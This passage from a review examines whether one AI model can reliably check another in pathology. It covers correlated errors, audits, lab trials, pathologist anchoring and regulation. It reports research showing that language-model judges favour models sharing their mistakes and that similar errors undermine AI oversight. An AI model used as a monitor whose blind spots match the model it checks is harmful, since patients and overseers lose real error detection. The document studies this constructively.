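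Papers differ on how much larger training sets help. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate benchmark paper, models' robustness scores on PathoROB ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. The scores had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. But *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which the hospital and scanner dominated the features regardless of the scale of training. Both can be true if more data weakens the hospital and scanner signature without removing it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also describes the signature as persisting in current models.

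### Shared errors in language models

Researchers have measured shared errors on a much larger scale in language models, which are used to write and check pathology reports. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On a second set of questions, which 349 models answered and which usually had ten answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

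Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more wrong answers. However, choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Suppose a checker flags a case whenever its answer differs from the first model's. The first model misnames 100 tumours, and the checker is also wrong on 50 of them. If both give the same wrong name in 60% of those 50 cases, the checker misses 30 errors and flags the other 70. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so it would miss all 50. Asking for a specific diagnosis can therefore reveal more errors than asking whether a slide contains cancer, but it can also cause false alarms when two correct models use different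 names for the same tumour.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader that accepted answers matching its own scored weaker models too highly, because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. It also marked correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A pathology group that uses one language model to measure another's error rate could have both problems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separate similarity from accuracy. This is necessary because two excellent models agree on most questions just by being right. They start from a measure called error consistency,

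k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same cases. The researchers' own version also takes into account which wrong answer each model gives and how probable the model considers each option.

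For significant errors on the 337 Erbil slides, error consistency is 0.46 between the task-specific and UNI-based models, 0.60 between the UNI-based and Virchow2-based models (the two based on foundation models), and 0.66 between the task-specific and Virchow2-based models. All three values use the first two pathologists as the reference, so they would be lower if the third pathologist was right.

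Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

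Both groups found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that this happens because better models get the easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. But mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains much of the trend.

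Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the shared errors, as on the Erbil slides, because two strong models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong. The results also come from older models and general questions, so the percentages can't be applied to today's pathology systems. But the results still give a hospital good reason to test two accurate models together before assuming that one can check the other.

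### Making the checker more independent

The most obvious way to reduce shared mistakes is to train the checker on different data. In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) found that foundation models trained on distinct groups of patients learned complementary features. Combining the predictions of CONCH and Virchow2 outperformed either model alone in 55% of tasks. This suggests that the two make partly different errors, although the researchers measured accuracy rather than how often both models failed on the same case. New labels matter as well as new slides, because labels from the same pathologists can carry the same mistakes into both models.

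Developers can also try to remove the hospital's signature through further training, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies to ten foundation models. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), similar training raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, and scores tended to level off near 0.9. The features became slightly worse at grouping TCGA tiles by disease, but this loss was small compared with the gain in robustness.

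De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can remove the signature completely without losing medical information. Hospitals treat different patients, so a feature that identifies a cancer centre may also be related to disease severity. The fine-tuning results suggest that a large reduction is possible with little loss. This might not reduce shared errors, since two robust models can still learn from the same wrong labels.

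A different kind of input can help where new training cannot. If a section is too thick for the nuclei to be seen clearly, every model lacks the same information. Scanning the section again adds little, as the results from the three scanners in the Erbil study suggest. Immunohistochemistry adds information that the H&E slide does not contain. A stain for cytokeratins, proteins found in epithelial cells, could show whether the doubtful cells in the Erbil biopsies were cancer or inflammation.

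It is hard to know when to order the extra stain. If the laboratory orders it only when two models disagree, it will miss the cases where both make the same mistake, including the cancer that all three models classified as benign. It would need another trigger, such as a check for thick or overstained tissue. GrandQC doesn't detect either fault, so a developer would have to add that check. Thick sections and heavy staining could be common in some laboratories, where the extra stains would take a lot of time and use a lot of tissue.

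Giving the checker a different task can also change which slides are hard for it. The Berlin anomaly detector learned what common stomach and colon tissue looks like, so a wrong cancer grade in a diagnostic model's training data would not affect it. But the simpler version of that detector uses features from a foundation model, and could share the diagnostic model's weaknesses if both used the same one. A checker with a different task also can't detect some errors, such as a wrong grade for a common cancer.

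A checker should also work without seeing the first model's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians and a language model diagnosed the same cases. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A checker that shares few mistakes with the first model when tested separately can therefore lose much of its independence if it sees the first model's report.

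A human reader may be less likely than a second model to repeat the first model's mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's. But they also cite a mammography study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

### Measuring overlap before deployment

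A hospital can use its own cases to measure how often two models are wrong on the same case, instead of guessing from how the models were built. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit for a clinician and a language model, and the method would also work for two pathology models. The two readers diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital compares both diagnoses with a reference diagnosis chosen in advance. It then counts how many cases both got right, only one got wrong, and both got wrong.

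In the researchers' worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8.0%, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half the observed rate. They suggest that a hospital could refuse to deploy a model if the ratio of observed to expected shared errors exceeds 1.2, and set a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

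That rule could reject a useful checker. In the example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases, and the model is right in most of those (8.0% of all cases). On a yes-or-no question, it would therefore catch 84% of the clinician's errors. Many hospitals would want such a checker if its false alarms were manageable. The ratio shows whether independence is a safe assumption, but the decision to deploy should depend more on the catch rate for dangerous errors.

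The ratio is also hard to measure. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in their example, even two readers with fully independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Most failures would occur because the audit had too few cases to rule out a ratio above 1.2.

Estimating a catch rate takes fewer cases, but still more than most studies have. If a first model misreads 2% of slides, a hospital needs about 5,000 slides with reliable diagnoses to find 100 errors. If the checker caught 50 of them, its true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The hospital could collect errors faster by saving every case in which a pathologist corrects the AI, but this would leave out the errors that pathologists also miss. It would therefore also need to use immunohistochemistry or an independent reading to check some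 cases in which the pathologist agreed with the AI.

Amoei and colleagues propose repeating the audit after any major change to the model. An update can make a model more accurate but a worse checker if it fixes errors that the other reader would have caught and adds a few that both readers make.

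## Daily AI review in a working laboratory, and how pathologists respond

A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it correctly. The final catch rate is therefore the checker's catch rate multiplied by the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. If a checker flags 90% of errors and pathologists correct 80% of those, the result is

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Out of 200 errors, 56 would still reach patients' records. The checker did not flag 20 of them, and the pathologists left the other 36 uncorrected despite the flag.

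Most studies of checkers measure only the first of these two rates. The evidence on the second comes from studies of AI working alongside pathologists, none of which tested one AI checking another.

### A daily check in Seoul

*Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation* (Ko, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-month trial at Seegene Medical Foundation, a Seoul laboratory that receives biopsies from about 400 clinics and hospitals. The AI checked pathologists' diagnoses, not another AI's output, but the trial is still useful evidence on workflow because the laboratory ran the check every day on almost all the stomach and bowel biopsies that four pathologists signed.

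Before the trial, the laboratory relied on random review. Each month, colleagues re-read about 12 slides per pathologist without knowing the original diagnosis. They usually found errors a month or two after the diagnosis, which was often too late to help the patient.

In the daily system, pathologists read glass slides under a microscope and signed their reports as usual. The laboratory then scanned the slides, and an AI model classified each one as malignant, dysplasia (abnormal growth that can turn into cancer) or negative. Software sorted the written diagnoses into the same three classes by keyword, so "carcinoma" meant malignant and "adenoma" usually meant dysplasia. The system flagged any slide on which the two classes differed. Pathologists could review it the next day, or a few hours later, with a heat map of the suspicious areas.

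When the laboratory had cut several slides from one block of tissue, the AI's most serious prediction for any slide became its prediction for the block. If the AI classified two slides as dysplasia, one as malignant and one as negative, its prediction for the block was malignant. A pathologist's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia would then trigger a flag. This rule makes a missed cancer less likely but causes more false alarms.

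Ko and colleagues ran the AI after sign-out partly because they feared that pathologists would come to depend on it. This kept the pathologist's first reading independent of the AI. A laboratory could use the same rule to compare two AI models, but it would have to do so before sign-out.

### What the reviewers found

The trial covered 26,133 slides from 12,734 patients. The AI agreed with the pathologist on 90.29% of the slides analyzed, leaving about 2,530 disagreements. Pathologists reviewed 814 slides, at most a third of the disagreements. Ko and colleagues say this followed their operating plan, but it is unclear what happened to the rest.

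The reviews led to eight corrections in seven patients. Four patients had a missed or underrated lesion. Two of them had rectal cancer, which the pathologist had diagnosed as inflammation in one patient and low-grade dysplasia in the other. The third had a precancerous growth in the rectum. In all three cases, the pathologist had overlooked one of several pieces of tissue on the slide. The fourth had a difficult stomach biopsy, and the laboratory changed the diagnosis from gastritis to probable low-grade dysplasia after cutting more sections and asking a second pathologist.

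The other three patients' cases had clerical errors. One report lacked its main diagnosis, another included a diagnosis that did not belong, and in the third case two specimens from the same patient had been switched.

Pathologists therefore reviewed about 100 slides for each correction. Many of the flags were false alarms caused by inflammation. The AI reported dysplasia or cancer on about 10% of the stomach biopsies that pathologists had diagnosed as gastritis or a benign polyp, and on 28% of bowel biopsies with active inflammation. It also missed disease that the pathologists had found, classifying 542 of 4,465 bowel slides with low-grade dysplasia as negative. If two AI models disagreed in this way, the disagreement would not show which model was wrong.

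The 814 reviews came to about three per pathologist per working day. Reviewing every disagreement would have meant about ten. Ko and colleagues report how many days corrections took but not how many minutes pathologists spent on each review, so the trial doesn't show how much of their time the false alarms took.

Pathologists recognised the errors after 1.2 days on average and corrected them after 3.4 days, before the patients had received their reports. In the 33 months before the trial, 11 corrections had taken an average of 40.2 days. During the trial, pathologists reading follow-up biopsies also found four missed diagnoses from 6 to 16 months earlier, which the patients' doctors said it was too late to revise.

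Ko and colleagues estimate that the system detected 17 to 30 times as many errors as the old methods, after adjusting for time and staff. The estimate is based on only eight errors, and much of the increase came from reviewing more slides. Random review had found disagreements on 18 of 5,209 slides (0.35%), while the system found eight errors among the 814 slides (1%), about three times as many per slide reviewed. The errors the system found also mattered more, since all eight led to a corrected diagnosis and none of the 18 disagreements did.

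The trial can't provide a catch rate, because only the AI checked the other 25,266 slides. Ko and colleagues argue that a slide needs no further check if the AI and the pathologist both call it negative. They point out that the pathologist agreed with 97.2% of the AI's negative calls. But this figure treats the pathologist's diagnosis as correct, so a lesion that both missed counts as a success. The researchers acknowledge that their system cannot detect such cases.

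Most of the corrected errors were also ones that another model processing the whole scan would not make, such as missing a piece of tissue because it lay outside the microscope's view or forgetting to type a diagnosis.

### When the AI shows a wrong answer

Pathologists in Seoul saw the AI's answer only after making their own diagnosis. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when pathologists see it while reading a case. Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, four senior and four junior, each diagnosed the same 658 lung cases with and without AI. Half used the AI in the first round and half in the second, with a four-week break between rounds. This crossover design compares each pathologist's diagnoses with and without AI.

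Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. The median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds. The following counts, from the trial's published results, separate the readings by whether the AI was right.

| AI's answer | Pathologist without AI | Readings | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 | 20 |
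| Right | Wrong | 797 | 473 | 324 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 | 82 |

Guo and colleagues define strict harm from adopting an erroneous prediction as a case in which a pathologist was right without the AI but gave the AI's wrong answer when using it. This happened in 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%).

That rate is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. It gave a wrong answer in 120 readings, and pathologists had the right diagnosis without AI in only 34 of these. With AI, they got 12 of those 34 wrong, about one in three. A less accurate model would give them many more chances to make this mistake.

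Pathologists' final answers matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%). This figure may overstate the AI's influence, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI.

In the same data, pathologists and AI appear to make mistakes on similar cases. Pathologists working without AI were right in 28% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with 85% of the readings where it was right. A laboratory that counts on pathologists to catch the AI's mistakes would therefore need them to be right in the cases where they are least accurate.

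All these figures on wrong answers come from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. Some of the 12 harmful changes may also be ordinary variation between two readings, since 20 correct diagnoses became wrong even though the AI displayed the right answer. Half the pathologists read the cases with AI first, so they did not abandon an earlier diagnosis.

The trial also gives a rough idea of how often pathologists accept a valid correction. In 797 readings, the pathologists were wrong without AI and the AI had the right answer. With AI, they got 473 of these right (59%). If reviewers corrected flagged errors at that rate, a checker that flagged 90% of errors would lead to only 53% of errors being corrected. A flag might work better because it tells the pathologist to look again, or worse if it comes without an alternative diagnosis.

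In an earlier study of a less accurate model, *Deep Learning for the Digital Pathologic Diagnosis of Cholangiocarcinoma and Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Uyumazturk, Kiani and colleagues (2019) asked 11 pathologists to distinguish the two main types of primary liver cancer on 80 slides. The distinction affects treatment, because a liver transplant is often an option for hepatocellular carcinoma but not for cholangiocarcinoma. The pathologists chose image regions to upload, and the model returned a probability for each cancer and a heat map.

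The model was right 84.2% of the time. Pathologists' accuracy was 89.7% without it and 91.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the effect depended heavily on whether the model was right. Its correct answers multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 4.3, while its wrong answers multiplied them by 0.25. A pathologist who is normally right 90% of the time would be right about 97% of the time when shown a correct answer and about 70% when shown a wrong one.

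### Time pressure and anchoring

In most laboratories, pathologists are busier than they would be in an experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image tiles. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task with it two weeks later. In each round, they had limited time for half of the tiles.

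AI improved participants' estimates overall, but wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

The researchers also examined anchoring, in which a number that people see pulls their own estimate towards it. A common measure is the weight of advice,

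w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, w is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's number had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. That is reasonable if the AI is as accurate as the expert, but it also carries half of any large AI error into the result.

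### Could a pass deepen reliance?

When a checking system doesn't flag an AI diagnosis, the pathologist may take this as a second opinion in its favour. If both models make the same mistake, the absence of a flag makes the wrong diagnosis look more trustworthy.

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with automated advice. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as in the lung trial, and an error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm. A false pass could lead to both, since the pathologist has a wrong answer to follow and no warning against it.

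A search of research preprints found no experiment that tested how pathologists respond when a checker passes an AI diagnosis, though one search is weak evidence that none exists. The closest study it found was *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which examines confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief) among pathologists working with AI. A suitable experiment would show pathologists the same wrong AI diagnosis with a pass, with a flag and with no checker, then compare how often they corrected it.

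Even without that experiment, it is possible to work out when greater reliance would cancel a checker's benefit. Let c be the checker's catch rate, s the share of flagged errors that pathologists correct, and r the share of passed errors that they still notice. The total share of errors corrected is

c × s + (1 − c) × r

In the lung trial, pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 22% of the cases where the AI was wrong. If they corrected a model's errors at that rate without a checker, 156 of 200 errors would remain. Suppose instead that a checker flags 90% of the errors and pathologists correct 59% of those flagged. In the worst case, they would rely on the checker so heavily that they noticed none of the errors it missed. Even then, only about 94 errors would remain, so the checker would still be well worth having.

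With a catch rate of 20%, close to what the brain-scan monitor achieved for missed bleeds, 176 errors would remain, more than with no checker. On these assumptions, the checker needs a catch rate above about 37% to reduce errors. The rates come from different settings, so 37% is not suitable as a hospital standard, but a weak checker could do harm if pathologists trust the results it passes.

The wording on the screen may matter. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, Casu (2026) recommends presenting AI results as "for review" instead of "confirmed". Casu is the chief medical officer of a pathology software company, and this is his opinion, not an experimental result. A checker could similarly display "no flag raised", which doesn't imply that the diagnosis is correct.

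### Relief from review work

The best argument for a checker is that most cases would otherwise get no second look. Ko and colleagues say pathologists cannot double-check every slide they sign out. In their trial, the AI checked nearly all the slides, and pathologists had to re-read only 3% of them. Some extra reliance on the AI's passes may be acceptable if the alternative is a random review of 12 slides a month.

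A laboratory could also use AI to reduce the second readings it already does. Guo and colleagues examined this in 250 biopsies and 271 frozen sections (slides that pathologists read during an operation to guide the surgeon). In the proposed workflow, one pathologist could sign a case without a second pathologist's review if the AI confidently predicted cancer.

| Type of case | Cases that could skip second review | AI's prediction of cancer correct |
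|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 68.8% | 100% |
| Frozen section | 83.0% | 99.1% |

The researchers estimate that the hospital could avoid about 1,350 second reviews of frozen sections a year. The rule applies only to predictions of cancer, so a case that the AI classifies as benign still gets its usual review.

The accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers, who had fixed the required accuracy in advance, chose the score thresholds on the same cases they used to report the results. About 172 biopsies qualified for the shortcut, so even with no errors among them, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%. The hospital had not yet put the workflow into practice, so the study doesn't show whether the first pathologist would read less carefully after seeing that the AI had cleared a case for single sign-out.

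Guo and colleagues also propose skipping some immunohistochemistry when the AI confidently predicts a positive result. This would avoid 44.5% of the stain orders they examined, with 96.6% of predictions correct. But skipping these stains would weaken error checking, because they can reveal a mistake that several models share.

### Official expectations

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, expects pathologists to stay responsible for AI-assisted diagnoses. In a February 2026 statement to Congress, reported by CAP Today (2026), it wrote, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." It also called for local pathologists to evaluate how well AI systems perform, which fits the evidence that error rates vary between hospitals.

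The College of American Pathologists (CAP) updated its accreditation checklists in December 2025. Its *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) presents the changes as a response to advances in digital pathology, among other things. Newitt (2026) reports that CAP revised the digital pathology section partly to keep up with AI. The changes she describes include rules for remote reading, such as a requirement that the patient's report identify where the pathologist reviewed the images.

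The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) also include new rules for digital slides. Laboratories must validate that a scan includes all the tissue visible on the glass slide, because a second model reading the same scan could not detect missing tissue. They must also be able to rescan a slide when a pathologist asks. According to the accompanying guidance, diagnostic AI may need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but neither of the two new standards requires a laboratory to monitor an AI's errors after installation.

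These documents set expectations for laboratories but do not show whether the FDA or another regulator has cleared a product specifically to monitor another pathology AI. A hospital buying a checker would need to ask the vendor which intended use the regulator approved, since approval to help diagnose cancer would not necessarily cover checking another company's model.

In its guidance on human error, CAP recommends that pathology groups have structured, documented and timely case reviews (summarised in *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors*, 2026). A laboratory could apply the same approach to AI by recording the first model's answer, the checker's verdict, the pathologist's diagnosis before and after seeing them, and the result of any further test. Casu suggests tracking who overturned whom and who was right. With those records, a laboratory could measure how often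 its pathologists correct flagged errors.
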